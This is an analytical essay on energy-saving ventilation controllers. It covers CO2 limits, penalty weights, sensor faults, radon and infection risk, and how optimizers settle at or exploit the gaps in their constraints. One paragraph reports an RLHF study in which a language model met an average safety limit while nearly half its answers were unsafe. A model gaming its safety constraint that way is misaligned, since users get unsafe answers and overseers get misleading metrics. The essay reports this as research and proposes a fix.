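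The organizers of the Smart Buildings Challenge plan to test the leading entries at four physical sites in 2027. They write that participants will never directly control the equipment and that the project "poses no foreseeable societal harm". That claim is fair for a simulated contest, but its accuracy in the live trials will depend on whether each building's own control system maintains a minimum flow of outdoor air per person, regardless of the new controller's commands. Staff could check this from the first day with airflow measurements and CO2 sensors, long before any effect on sick leave became detectable.

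## A CO2 limit as the constraint on an energy-saving controller

Many real buildings have a CO2 limit, a safeguard that the Smart Buildings Challenge lacks. A controller subject to this limit can reduce outdoor air only until CO2 reaches it, which rules out extreme settings such as a nearly closed damper in a full office. But an energy-saving controller tends to settle at the limit, where people may get much less outdoor air than before. The limit also does little to control pollutants that come from the building or the ground.

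### Demand-controlled ventilation

Engineers usually size a room's outdoor air supply for a full room. Suppose a classroom for 20 people gets 180 L/s, or 9 L/s each. When five people are there, each gets 36 L/s. Demand-controlled ventilation reduces the supply when fewer people are present, usually with a CO2 sensor in place of a head count. With five people, it could cut the supply to 45 L/s and still give each person 9 L/s. When it is 20 K colder outside than inside, that saves about 3.2 kW of heating.

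Lu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Advances in research and applications of CO2-based demand-controlled ventilation in commercial buildings*, review two decades of work on such systems. In the simplest version, the controller opens the outdoor damper when CO2 rises above a setpoint and closes it toward a minimum when CO2 falls below. The manual for the American ventilation standard describes a more gradual version:

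Q = Q_min + (Q_design − Q_min) × (C − C_min) / (C_design − C_min)

Q_design is the outdoor airflow for a full room, and Q_min is the airflow at minimum occupancy. C is the measured CO2 concentration, and C_design and C_min are the steady concentrations at those two airflows. This version starts opening the damper long before CO2 reaches its upper value, so it saves less energy than a single setpoint.

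Lu and colleagues report cost savings of 2.7 to 12.5 percent in offices that the system treats as one zone, and 0.3 to 46 percent in offices with several zones. The largest savings come in places where the number of people changes unpredictably, such as auditoriums, gyms and shops. Much of the energy saved would have been wasted, because nobody benefits from ventilating an auditorium for more people than are in it.

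### A learned controller with a CO2 override

In May 2026, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, combined demand-controlled ventilation with reinforcement learning. Their learned controller sets the speed of a fan that supplies air at 12 °C. It receives only the room temperature and the difference from 22 °C, and its reward is

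reward = −(T_room − 22)².

The reward includes neither energy nor CO2. When the room needs little cooling, the controller earns the highest reward by slowing the fan, which also reduces the supply of outdoor air.

A separate rule limits how far this can go. Every second, it calculates how much outdoor air would hold CO2 at 1,000 ppm:

Q_needed = N × G / (C_limit − C_out)

N is the number of people in the building, and the other symbols are those of the CO2 balance. If the learned controller sets the airflow below this value, the rule overrides it. The simulation then warms the supply air to keep the extra flow from overcooling the room, so the override does not reduce the controller's reward. An economizer brings in more outdoor air when it contains less heat and moisture than the indoor air. Otherwise the system takes in only the outdoor air needed to meet the CO2 limit.

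Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues tested the system in a 24-hour simulation of a 1,200-cubic-metre building with up to 150 people and outdoor temperatures between 20 and 30 °C. They compared it with three controllers that took in a fixed share of outdoor air, including a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry.

| Controller | CO2 | Cooling energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | peaks above 1,300 ppm | 2,776 |
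| PID | mostly around 920 ppm | 2,760 |
| Learned, fixed share of outdoor air | below 910 ppm | 2,762 |
| Learned, with CO2 rule and economizer | follows the 1,000 ppm limit | 2,609 |

Together, the CO2 rule and the economizer saved 5.5 percent compared with the plain learned controller, but raised CO2. Under the paper's assumptions, outdoor air at the highest CO2 concentrations fell from about 19.6 to 16.7 L/s per person. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues contradict their own results when they write that they achieved the savings with the lowest CO2.

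Learning does not seem to have contributed to the saving either, because the plain learned controller used as much energy as the PID controller. The saving came from rules the engineers wrote by hand, and a PID controller with the same rules might have saved as much. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from supplying less outdoor air. The outdoor air was below 22 °C for about seven hours by the paper's temperature formula, so free cooling could account for a large part.

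The simulation is a weak guide to real buildings for several reasons:

- The override uses the true number of people, which a real building would have to estimate from a sensor.
- The paper assumes that each person gives off 0.01 L/s of CO2, almost twice the 0.0052 L/s that Guo and colleagues use. With the lower figure, the same airflow would hold CO2 near 710 ppm. A controller that followed a real sensor up to 1,000 ppm could therefore cut outdoor air to 8.7 L/s per person.
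- The formula for occupancy gives anything from −10 to 150 people, although the paper states a range of 70 to 150.
- In the code printed in the paper, the room temperature drifts toward 22 °C whatever the controller does, so that code cannot have produced the results.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues plan to test the controller on a real air handler. One clear strength of their design is that the learned controller cannot sacrifice air quality to save energy, because the override supplies the calculated minimum however badly the controller has learned.

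### What a limit of 1,000 ppm permits

In that simulation, CO2 followed the limit because the engineers wrote a rule that supplied the minimum outdoor air. A controller that minimizes energy would also bring CO2 to the limit without such a rule. On the cold day in the earlier examples, each L/s of outdoor air takes 24 W to heat, so the controller saves energy by closing the damper until CO2 reaches the limit. The limit corresponds to the lower bound in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The controller would keep CO2 below the limit only when outdoor air provides free cooling.

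Once conditions are steady, a CO2 limit ensures a minimum outdoor airflow, which can be calculated from the CO2 balance. The table assumes that each person produces 0.0052 L/s of CO2 and that outdoor air contains 420 ppm. The last column uses the simple form of the Wells–Riley equation, in which long-range infection risk is inversely proportional to the outdoor airflow, Q.

| CO2 limit (ppm) | Outdoor air at the limit (L/s per person) | Heating power (W per person) | Long-range infection risk (800 ppm = 1) |
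|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 13.7 | 328 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 215 | 1.5 |
| 1,200 | 6.7 | 160 | 2.1 |
| 1,400 | 5.3 | 127 | 2.6 |

A controller can cut a building's ventilation from 14 to 9 L/s per person without violating a 1,000 ppm limit. This saves 120 W per person on the cold day, or about ten cents over eight hours, and raises the long-range infection risk by 56 percent. The operator sees a lower bill and a CO2 reading within the limit.

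The effect on total infections is much smaller. Virus particles also settle and decay, which reduces the increase in long-range risk to about 45 percent in the crowded classroom from the earlier example and 23 percent in the spacious test office. If people originally caught 5 to 20 percent of their infections from the building's air, even the full 56 percent increase would raise total infections by only 3 to 11 percent. Evidence for a benefit from ventilation above 10 L/s per person is also limited. Still, a few percent more infections could easily cost more than ten cents per person a day during an influenza season.

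The same limit guarantees children less air than adults, because children exhale less CO2. At the 0.0043 L/s of CO2 that Mendell and colleagues give for a schoolchild, 1,000 ppm corresponds to 7.4 L/s of air per person. Guaranteeing each child 9 L/s would require a limit of about 900 ppm.

### Filters, purifiers and sick people

For a given disease and length of stay, a CO2 limit also limits the average number of people whom one infected person infects through shared air, provided that only ventilation removes the virus. *Risk assessment for long- and short-range airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2* shows that this average is then proportional to the CO2 above the outdoor level. Adding people to the room raises both the CO2 and the number who can catch the virus, while adding outdoor air lowers both the CO2 and the amount of virus each person inhales.

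CO2 does not track long-range infection risk when a room has filters, because filters remove virus but not CO2. In the test office, which gets 9 L/s of outdoor air per person, the main filter adds the equivalent of about 5 L/s of clean air per person and the portable purifier adds another 30, for a total of about 44 L/s. The CO2 settles near 1,000 ppm with or without the filters. A room at 790 ppm with no filtration gets only 14 L/s of clean air per person, so its long-range risk is about three times as high despite its lower CO2.

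If a controller that minimized energy under a CO2 limit also controlled the purifier, it would keep the purifier off all year, because switching it off saves 42 W and leaves CO2 unchanged. The long-range infection risk would triple, and the CO2 limit would still be met.

The limit also stays the same however many people in the building are ill. *Time and spatially resolved tracking of the air quality*, a study of public transport, warns against using its measurements to assess passengers' infection risk. It still recommends 1,000 ppm as a criterion, because low CO2 in a full vehicle indicates a high rate of air exchange. That use is reasonable, but an operator who wants more protection during an outbreak has to lower the limit or add filtration.

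### Formaldehyde and other emissions at low occupancy

The American standard requires some outdoor air per square metre of floor because carpets, furniture and building materials emit formaldehyde and other gases whether or not anyone is there. A CO2 limit covers only the part of the standard that depends on the number of people. The next table compares the two in the test office.

| People present | Outdoor air the standard requires (L/s for the room) | Outdoor air at a steady 1,000 ppm (L/s for the room) |
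|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 54 |
| 3 | 24 | 27 |
| 1 | 19 | 9 |

The limit is stricter than the standard when the office is full but permits less than half the required air when only one person is there. Formaldehyde could then reach six times its level with six people present, if the office emitted it at a constant rate and only the supplied outdoor air removed it. The real increase would be smaller, because air also leaks in through the walls and windows and materials emit less formaldehyde as it builds up in the air.

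The limit does not guarantee even 9 L/s. If no outdoor air comes in, one person adds about 69 ppm of CO2 an hour to a room of this size. After an eight-hour day, the concentration would be about 970 ppm, so the controller could keep the damper shut all day without reaching the limit.

Persily, Musser and colleagues (2003) studied this problem for NIST in *Simulations of Indoor Air Quality and Ventilation Impacts of Demand Controlled Ventilation*. They simulated an office, a conference room, a lecture hall, a classroom and a fast food restaurant in six American cities. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, CO2-based control used 10 to 80 percent less energy than a constant ventilation rate. Average CO2 rose by only about 100 ppm, but VOC levels were two to three times as high. Someone watching only the CO2 readings would have missed most of the change in the air. Persily and colleagues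 found that absolute VOC levels stayed low, though, so the harm may have been slight.

### Radon in airtight homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground and causes lung cancer. Its level doesn't depend on how many people are inside, so a CO2 limit gives hardly any protection against it. The best estimate of what can happen when energy savings reduce ventilation comes from homes without these controllers. In *Home energy efficiency and radon related risk of lung cancer*, Milner, Shrubsole and colleagues (2014) modelled what would happen if England sealed its homes against draughts.

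In the model, average air leakage fell from 13 to 7 cubic metres an hour per square metre of the building's surface, in a standard pressure test. Without extra ventilation, average radon rose from 21.2 to 33.2 becquerels per cubic metre (Bq/m³), or 57 percent. Studies of lung cancer patients suggest that each additional 100 Bq/m³ raises the risk of dying of lung cancer by 16 percent. An increase of 12 Bq/m³ raises an individual's risk by only about 2 percent, but it would affect almost everyone in the country. The predicted harm peaks decades after the change, at 278 additional deaths and 4,700 lost years of life annually.

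Milner and colleagues also modelled several ways of restoring the ventilation:

| Change to England's homes | Average radon (Bq/m³) |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2 |
| Sealed, no added ventilation | 33.2 |
| Sealed, with window vents and extractor fans, plus heat-recovery ventilation in the most airtight fifth | 19.6 |
| The same, but a tenth of the heat-recovery systems fail | 21.8 |

With only the vents and extractor fans, 40 percent of which did not work or were not used, the peak was still about 100 additional deaths a year. If all of them had worked, radon would have been slightly below its present level, but much of the energy saving would have been lost. Heat recovery avoids this trade-off as long as the system works. When a system failed in a very airtight home, radon could in some circumstances rise by more than 1,000 Bq/m³, although the national average hardly changed.

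The study also illustrates how a limit can miss harm that occurs below it. British authorities advise action in homes above 200 Bq/m³, but more than 90 percent of the radon deaths in the model came from homes below that level. Sealing the homes put another 750,000 people above it, but most of the additional harm came from small increases in millions of homes that stayed below it. Under a CO2 limit of 1,000 ppm, a controller could likewise let the level rise from 700 to 990 ppm.

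Measurements support the model to some extent. *Home energy efficiency and radon* (Symonds, Rees and colleagues, 2019) matched radon readings from 470,689 British homes with records of energy improvements. Typical radon levels were 67 percent higher in homes with double glazing than in homes with no recorded improvement, 47 percent higher with loft insulation and 32 percent higher with wall insulation. But the study mostly compared different homes rather than the same homes before and after the work, and many of the readings came from high-radon areas. Draught-proofing, which should reduce leakage most directly, showed no clear association. Some of the differences probably reflect where the improved homes were.

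None of these figures carries over directly to offices, because people spend fewer hours there and radon mostly affects the lowest floors. But the basic mechanism still applies. In the model, radon rose especially steeply below about 0.3 air changes per hour, and the test office with one occupant at the CO2 limit would get only 0.12.

### Faulty sensors and faulty dampers

A CO2 limit relies on an accurate sensor. Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings*, checked 208 sensors in 34 buildings, 90 of them with calibration gases at several concentrations. At 1,010 ppm, the average error was −9 ppm because sensors that read too high balanced those that read too low. The typical error, ignoring direction, was 138 ppm. Forty percent of the sensors were off by more than 75 ppm, the most that California's building code allowed,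 and 13 percent were off by more than 300 ppm.

Under a 1,000 ppm limit, a sensor that reads 300 ppm too low lets the true level rise to 1,300 ppm, which cuts outdoor air from 9 to 5.9 L/s per person. A sensor that reads 200 ppm too high raises it to 13.7 L/s. Averaged over many buildings, the effects on infection risk roughly cancel, because long-range risk is proportional to the CO2 above the outdoor level. But an operator looking for wasted energy is more likely to find and replace the sensors that read too high. Sensors that read too low save energy, so their errors may last longer.

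Fisk and colleagues also examined nine badly inaccurate sensors in the laboratory. Four gave almost the same output whatever the CO2 level, although they were still in use. None of the facility managers they asked had calibrated a sensor since its installation. The study is 16 years old and some sensors have improved, but Lu and colleagues still found large uncertainties in 2022, even among cheap sensors of the same model.

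The sensor's location also affects its reading. In some occupied meeting rooms, Fisk and colleagues measured differences of more than 200 ppm between points on the walls. Larger errors can occur when one sensor in the return duct serves many rooms, because it measures only their average. If four rooms are at 800 ppm and a meeting room with the same airflow is at 1,800 ppm, the sensor reads 1,000 ppm. The controller detects no violation, even though the people in the meeting room get less than 4 L/s each. In a survey of 98 Minnesota buildings with demand-controlled ventilation, about a fifth had a sensor in the return duct.

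Even a correct CO2 reading does not help if the damper does not respond to it. Lu and colleagues describe tests in four offices and two schools whose demand-controlled ventilation dated from 2006 to 2008. In one building, the signal from the CO2 sensor did not move the damper. All six buildings failed a test of whether they delivered the right amount of outdoor air, which the investigators blamed on poor adjustment and incomplete design documents. Six buildings are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and newly built Swedish schools with the same kind of control had satisfactory CO2 levels. Regular airflow measurements would catch many of these faults, but a CO2 limit in the software does not ensure that anyone takes those measurements.

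### Why a limit still helps, and what a floor adds

A CO2 limit is still much better than no limit. At full occupancy, a working 1,000 ppm limit ensures at least 9 L/s per person in the test office, above the 5 L/s the American standard requires. Without any limit, the settings the Smart Buildings Challenge permits could leave the same office with less than 1 L/s per person. The evidence on infection is strongest at such low rates, so the limit prevents the ventilation cuts that are most likely to do harm. It is also cheap, and engineers can add it to almost any controller without agreeing on the value of a sick day.

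Designers can cover some of the gaps by setting a minimum outdoor airflow per square metre that applies regardless of the CO2 reading. Lu and colleagues report that many researchers recommend the area component of the American standard for this minimum, but that there is no consensus. In the test office this comes to 17 L/s, which takes about 400 W to heat on the cold day. With one person present, that is nearly twice the outdoor airflow that would hold CO2 at a steady 1,000 ppm. The minimum also prevents the controller from keeping the damper shut all day.

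The floor also limits the harm from a failed sensor. If the reading sticks at 500 ppm while six people are at work, each of them still gets 2.8 L/s and CO2 levels off near 2,300 ppm. That is poor ventilation, but without the floor there might be almost none. The floor does not account for filters or for who is ill. It also gives this office only 0.22 air changes per hour, which is in the range where Milner and colleagues' radon curves are steep. A ground-floor office in a high-radon area needs its own radon measurement.

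### The EU buildings directive

The European Union's 2024 directive on the energy performance of buildings requires member states to consider indoor environmental quality when they set energy requirements, to avoid harms such as inadequate ventilation. New non-residential buildings that meet its zero-emission standard must have devices that monitor and regulate indoor air quality. Existing non-residential buildings must get them during a major renovation, where technically and economically feasible. Member states may extend the requirement to homes.

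The directive leaves air quality standards to the member states, so its effect on controllers depends on national rules. If a state required sensors but set no CO2 limit, the sensors would show a loss of outdoor air but not prevent it. Requiring sensors without calibration would repeat the problem of inaccurate readings that Fisk and colleagues found in American buildings.

Member states had until 29 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. On 15 July the European Commission sent formal notices to all 27 because none had reported doing so in full, according to the EU Construction Platform's *Commission urges EU countries to implement reinforced building energy rules* (2026). They had two months to respond, after which the Commission could issue a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can take a state to court. The Commission's *March infringements package* (2026) names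 Austria, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden among the states that had also missed an earlier deadline, the end of 2025, for submitting draft renovation plans. The notices cover the whole directive, so a state that received one may already require air quality sensors under its own law.

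## Constraint or weighted penalty: two comparisons in building control

A designer can build a limit, such as 1,000 ppm of CO2, into a controller either as a constraint that forbids violations or as a weighted penalty for them in the objective. Two papers from November 2026 compared these approaches in simulated buildings. For a controller that plans with a model, a high enough penalty weight has the same effect as a constraint, but the weight needed differs from building to building. Controllers that learn by trial and error can violate the limit even when the weight is high enough.

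### Three ways to write a requirement

Suppose that at each time step t a controller incurs a cost k_t, such as energy, and a violation v_t, the amount by which it misses the requirement. The violation is zero when the controller meets the requirement. With a fixed weight w, the task is to

minimize the average of k_t + w × v_t.

In a Lagrangian method, an algorithm adjusts the weight during training. The designer chooses a tolerated average violation, v_max, and the task becomes

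minimize over controllers, and maximize over λ ≥ 0, the average of k_t + λ × (v_t − v_max).

In practice, the weight λ rises while the average violation exceeds the tolerated one and falls otherwise. After each round of training,

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η × (average violation − v_max)),

where η sets how fast the weight changes. The method comes from work on constrained Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a limit on the expected total of a second cost. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the controller learns quickly under the current weight, while the weight rises slowly until the controller meets the limit.

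The strictest formulation has no weight:

minimize the average of k_t, subject to v_t = 0 at every step.

To enforce a constraint, the controller needs a model that predicts which actions will meet it, so the constraint applies to the model's prediction. The designer also has to decide what the controller does when no action meets the constraint, for example on a morning when the heating cannot warm the building in time.

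### Shadow prices and exact penalties

The shadow price of a limit is how much the minimized quantity, here heating power, rises when the limit is tightened by one unit. On the cold day in the earlier examples, holding CO2 at C ppm takes 124,800 / (C − 420) watts of heating per person. At 1,000 ppm this is 215 W, and lowering the limit by 1 ppm adds about 0.37 W, which is the shadow price.

The limit can be replaced with a penalty for each ppm above 1,000. If the penalty is more than 0.37 W per ppm, each extra ppm adds more penalty than it saves in power, so the best setting is exactly 1,000 ppm. If the penalty is lower, the controller lets CO2 rise until the next ppm saves no more than the penalty. The table gives the steady CO2 level for three differences between indoor and outdoor temperature.

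| Charge (W per ppm over 1,000) | 10 K difference | 20 K difference | 30 K difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,210 ppm | 1,540 ppm | 1,790 ppm |
| 0.2 | 1,000 ppm | 1,210 ppm | 1,390 ppm |
| 0.4 | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 1,100 ppm |
| 0.6 | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm | 1,000 ppm |

An engineer who tuned the penalty to 0.2 in October would see the controller stay within the limit, and might not discover until January that the penalty was too low.

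A penalty is called exact if it reproduces the constrained solution once its weight exceeds the shadow price. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) analyzes such penalties for MPC. A penalty that grows in proportion to the violation can be exact. A squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny violation, so the controller always exceeds the limit slightly if doing so saves energy. The flat penalty that Guo and colleagues used has a different weakness, because once CO2 has passed 1,000 ppm, letting it rise to 1,500 ppm does not increase the penalty.

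The penalty must also apply only to the violation. If the designer penalized every ppm of CO2, including those below the limit, only a weight of exactly 0.37 W per ppm would hold the office at 1,000 ppm. In some problems, no weight on the whole quantity works. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which every weight below 1 leads the optimizer to ignore the limit, and every weight above 1 leads it to go further than the limit requires, with a large loss in performance. The paper exempts penalties on violations from this criticism.

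### A weight that failed in new buildings

Chen and colleagues tested the exact-penalty result in the Smart Buildings Challenge. They ran their MPC controller with the temperature band as a hard limit and then with four penalty weights instead. They did this first on the 30 training scenarios and then on 48 new buildings they created with the challenge's generator.

| Treatment of the temperature band | Loss, training scenarios | Part due to discomfort | Loss, 48 unseen buildings | Part due to discomfort |
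|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 11.49 | 1.10 |
| Weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 52.97 | 44.75 |
| Weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 630.9 | 629.0 |

Losses are in thousandths, and lower is better. Weights are in watts per kelvin of violation. The highest weight matched the hard limit everywhere, as the theory predicts. A weight of 10,000 performed best on the training scenarios, by 0.2 percent, but did 3.9 percent worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings. With a weight of 3,000, the controller sacrificed comfort in almost every unseen building.

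The 3.9 percent is an average of widely varying results. The weight of 10,000 did more than 1 percent worse than the hard limit in only six of the 48 buildings. The loss was 11.6 percent higher in Phoenix and unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the two versions scored practically the same. A designer can also avoid the problem by choosing a huge weight, but the penalty then effectively becomes a hard limit.

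Chen and colleagues estimated the shadow price by comparing the weights of 10,000 and 3,000 on the training scenarios. The lower weight reduced energy and carbon loss by 0.15 units for each unit of discomfort it added. The score's comfort weight of 0.6 is about four times that, so keeping to the comfort band improves the score.

The estimate is rough. The same calculation for the unseen buildings gives only 0.03, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the shadow price is higher there. At a weight of 3,000, those buildings became so uncomfortable that the average over the interval is a poor guide to the shadow price at the edge of the band.

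A weighted penalty can work better than a hard limit. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the training scores with a comfort weight of 0.006, the controller with a penalty weight of 1,000 scored 28 percent better than the one with a hard limit. If people valued comfort that little, strict compliance would waste energy. Similarly, tightening the office's CO2 limit from 1,000 to 900 ppm costs about 4 cents per person on the cold day, so it is worthwhile only if the health benefit is worth more than that.

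### Learned controllers and the same requirement

The exact-penalty result describes the best possible controller, which training may never find. Chen and colleagues examined this with three versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The first used the challenge's fixed comfort weight, and the second used a Lagrangian weight. The third, the projection version, used a model to check each action and replace any that would take the temperature outside the band with the nearest action that would keep it inside. The table gives the loss in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

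| Training steps | Fixed weight | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The fixed-weight controller never learned to stay within the band, although its weight was well above the estimated shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too diluted, because all zones shared one reward and the algorithm could hardly link a violation to the zone that caused it. The Lagrangian weight started at 1 and rose to 50 or more, which amplified the signal.

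Projection kept people comfortable from the start, but after about 1.3 million steps the controller began to use more energy. Chen and colleagues do not know why. The algorithm may have attributed results to the action the controller proposed, when the building had received the corrected one.

These rankings are tentative because they are based on only two or three training runs per version and four one-week test scenarios. On the challenge's public leaderboard, the best of these learned controllers had about three times the loss of the hard-limit MPC controller.

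### Twelve weights in one heated house

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, made a finer comparison in a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They tested MPC and two reinforcement learning methods, SAC and DDPG, at twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2. For the strict constraint, they gave MPC a weight of 1,000 and used Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, with the weight capped at 100. They measured violations in kelvin-hours (K h), so two degrees outside the band for three hours counts as 6 K h. The results are averages over three two-week tests.

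| Method | Energy at weight 2 (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) | Energy, strict version (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 | +7% |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 | +33% |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 | +30% |

At a weight of 2, the choice of algorithm changed energy use by at most about 2 percent, while switching to the strict version changed it by 7 to 33 percent. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight matter more than the algorithm.

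That holds for the weighted versions but not for the strict ones, where the learning methods used at least 20 percent more energy than MPC and still violated the band more.

The 33 percent increase in energy also depends on the cap. Liebeskind and colleagues set this cap on violations to zero, but some violation was unavoidable because the house had no cooling and a test could begin with the temperature outside the band. The Lagrangian weight could therefore only rise, and it reached 100 in all ten training runs. With a cap of 10, the increase would probably have been smaller. Even the strict MPC controller used a penalty, so the comparison is between a weight of 2 and much larger weights.

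The experiment shows how steeply the shadow price can rise. At the lowest weights, the controllers did not heat at all, and the house averaged about 7 K outside its temperature band over the two weeks. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour outside the band took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the strict version of MPC took 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided.

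Designers rarely calculate penalty weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement learning studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. This can be slow because each trial may require a new training run. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, finding a weight that kept a neural network within a size limit took seven runs, while a constrained method could meet the limit in one.

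Another objection to setting penalty weights by trial and error is that it makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a weight may have the same effect on the air as raising a CO2 limit from 1,000 to 1,400 ppm, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the limit is a visible decision that someone can challenge.

### A crowded Monday and a passing average

A controller can meet a limit on an average while exceeding that limit at individual steps. Suppose a meeting room is in use for 40 hours a week, with 20 people for two hours on Monday and four people for the other 38 hours. The table compares three ways of ventilating it, ignoring the time CO2 takes to build up.

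| Ventilation | CO2 in Monday's meeting (ppm) | CO2 at other times (ppm) | Weekly average (ppm) | Outdoor air for the week (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50 L/s | 2,500 | 840 | 920 | 7,200 |
| Least air that keeps the weekly average at 1,000 ppm | 1,640 | 970 | 1,000 | 5,820 |
| Least air that keeps every hour at 1,000 ppm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,200 |

The constant supply easily meets a weekly average limit of 1,000 ppm CO2, although the 20 people at Monday's meeting get only 2.5 L/s each. An optimizer limited only by the weekly average would also under-ventilate the meeting, because lowering CO2 by 1 ppm takes more air in a full room than in a nearly empty one, while the average counts both hours equally. The optimizer uses 6 percent less outdoor air than the hourly limit requires, but someone who comes to the meeting with influenza infects about twice as many people through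 the shared air.

Averaging over person-hours instead of hours would catch this case. That average is about 1,180 ppm with the constant supply and 1,110 ppm with the optimized one, so both would fail.

The same problem occurs in language models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation". If a model's answer to one prompt scores −10 for harm and its answer to another scores 5, the average meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, a model met the limit on average while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. The paper proposes counting only the positive part of each score, so that very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones.

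Chen et al. and Liebeskind et al. also count only violations, so a comfortable afternoon could not offset a cold morning. But if the tolerated average violation is above zero, a controller can still concentrate its violations in a short period. In the optimized week, the CO2 excess averages 32 ppm over the 40 hours, but all of it occurs during one meeting.

*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the user set such a tolerance directly. A budget of 0.02 K h per 15-minute step allows an average violation of 0.08 K, which could mean 0.08 K all the time or 8 K for 1 percent of the time. When the controller has used less than its budget, it loosens the temperature band to save energy, by at most 1 K in the simulations and 0.5 K in an occupied Swiss house. In three six-day tests in the house, average violations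 stayed close to or below the budget. The cap on loosening matters as much as the budget, because it makes the controller less likely to save up unused budget and use it all on one very cold night.

Rules for real buildings can combine both kinds of limit. One example is the official guidance for English schools, *Ventilation, thermal comfort and indoor air quality* (2014, last updated 2018). According to CIBSE Journal, it requires mechanically ventilated classrooms to keep their daily average carbon dioxide below 1,000 ppm and to exceed 1,500 ppm for no more than 20 consecutive minutes a day. The optimized Monday would break both limits.

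### What neither comparison could test

In both November papers, the requirement was a temperature band that the designers had already specified and the sensors already measured. An engineer who has decided to limit CO2 can use the papers to learn how to enforce the limit, but not to discover that a controller needs one.

A variable that the controller omits has a weight of zero, which is below any positive shadow price. A Lagrangian method does not correct this, because it raises the weight only in response to a measured violation. A hard limit on temperature does not guarantee fresh air either.

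Adding the missing health outcome as a constraint would not always be enough, because a Lagrangian method has to measure violations many times during training. A school, for example, would need years of records to detect a 5 percent rise in illness absence.

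## Putting infection risk and air quality into the objective

A controller cannot learn from a building's records how the damper affects illness, but a designer can put an estimate of that effect into the objective. Since 2021, several research groups have designed controllers that account for CO2, fine particles or a calculated infection risk, and have tested them almost entirely in simulation. Even a rough estimate of the harm to health can work much better than none, provided the controller can lower the estimate only by protecting people.

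### The Pareto front and what a weighted sum can miss

The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal settings, where improving one goal always worsens another. In the invented office from earlier, an outdoor air rate of q costs 0.02q dollars per person per day in energy and 1.2/q in ill health, so every value of q is on the front.

A weighted sum picks one point on the front. If the controller minimizes

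energy cost + w × health cost,

it chooses q = √(60w), which is 7.7 L/s for a weight of 1 and 3.9 L/s for a weight of 0.25. This front is convex, meaning that it bends toward zero cost along its whole length, so every point on it is the best choice for some weight.

That is not true of every front. Suppose an old fan has three speeds and wastes power at the middle one.

| Fan speed | Energy cost (cents per person per day) | Health cost (cents per person per day) |
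|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 48 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| High | 20 | 12 |

All three speeds are on the front, but the medium speed never has the lowest sum, whatever the weight. The low speed has the lowest sum when the weight is below about 0.42, and the high speed does when it is above that. At 0.42, those two tie at 25 cents, while the medium speed comes to 27.5 cents. The medium speed would be selected if the health cost were constrained to stay under 35 cents.

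Missing the medium speed often does no harm. If both columns show true costs, the right weight is 1 and the high speed is best. Alternating daily between the low and high speeds gives the same average health cost as the medium speed, 30 cents, for 12.5 cents of energy instead of 15. The medium speed is useful only when the limit has to hold every day rather than on average.

Real equipment often offers separate options like these. Alexi, Rosenfeld and Lazebnik (2022), in *The Trade-Off between Airborne Pandemic Control and Energy Consumption*, compared opening a window with running a fan or an air conditioner in classrooms, meeting rooms and hospital rooms. They measured the devices in real rooms and simulated the spread of COVID-19. All three options were on the Pareto front in each type of room, so the choice between them depends on how much energy people would use to avoid an infection.

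### Infection-risk controllers from the pandemic

In 2021, Risbeck, Bazant and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Multiobjective Optimization of Indoor Airborne Disease Transmission Risk*, combined models of airflow, energy use and airborne transmission so that an optimizer could trade energy against infection risk. Two years later the group applied similar models to measurements from rooms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Risbeck, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven control of airborne infection risk and energy use in buildings*, start from a form of the Wells–Riley equation:

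R = q × p × N / Q_clean

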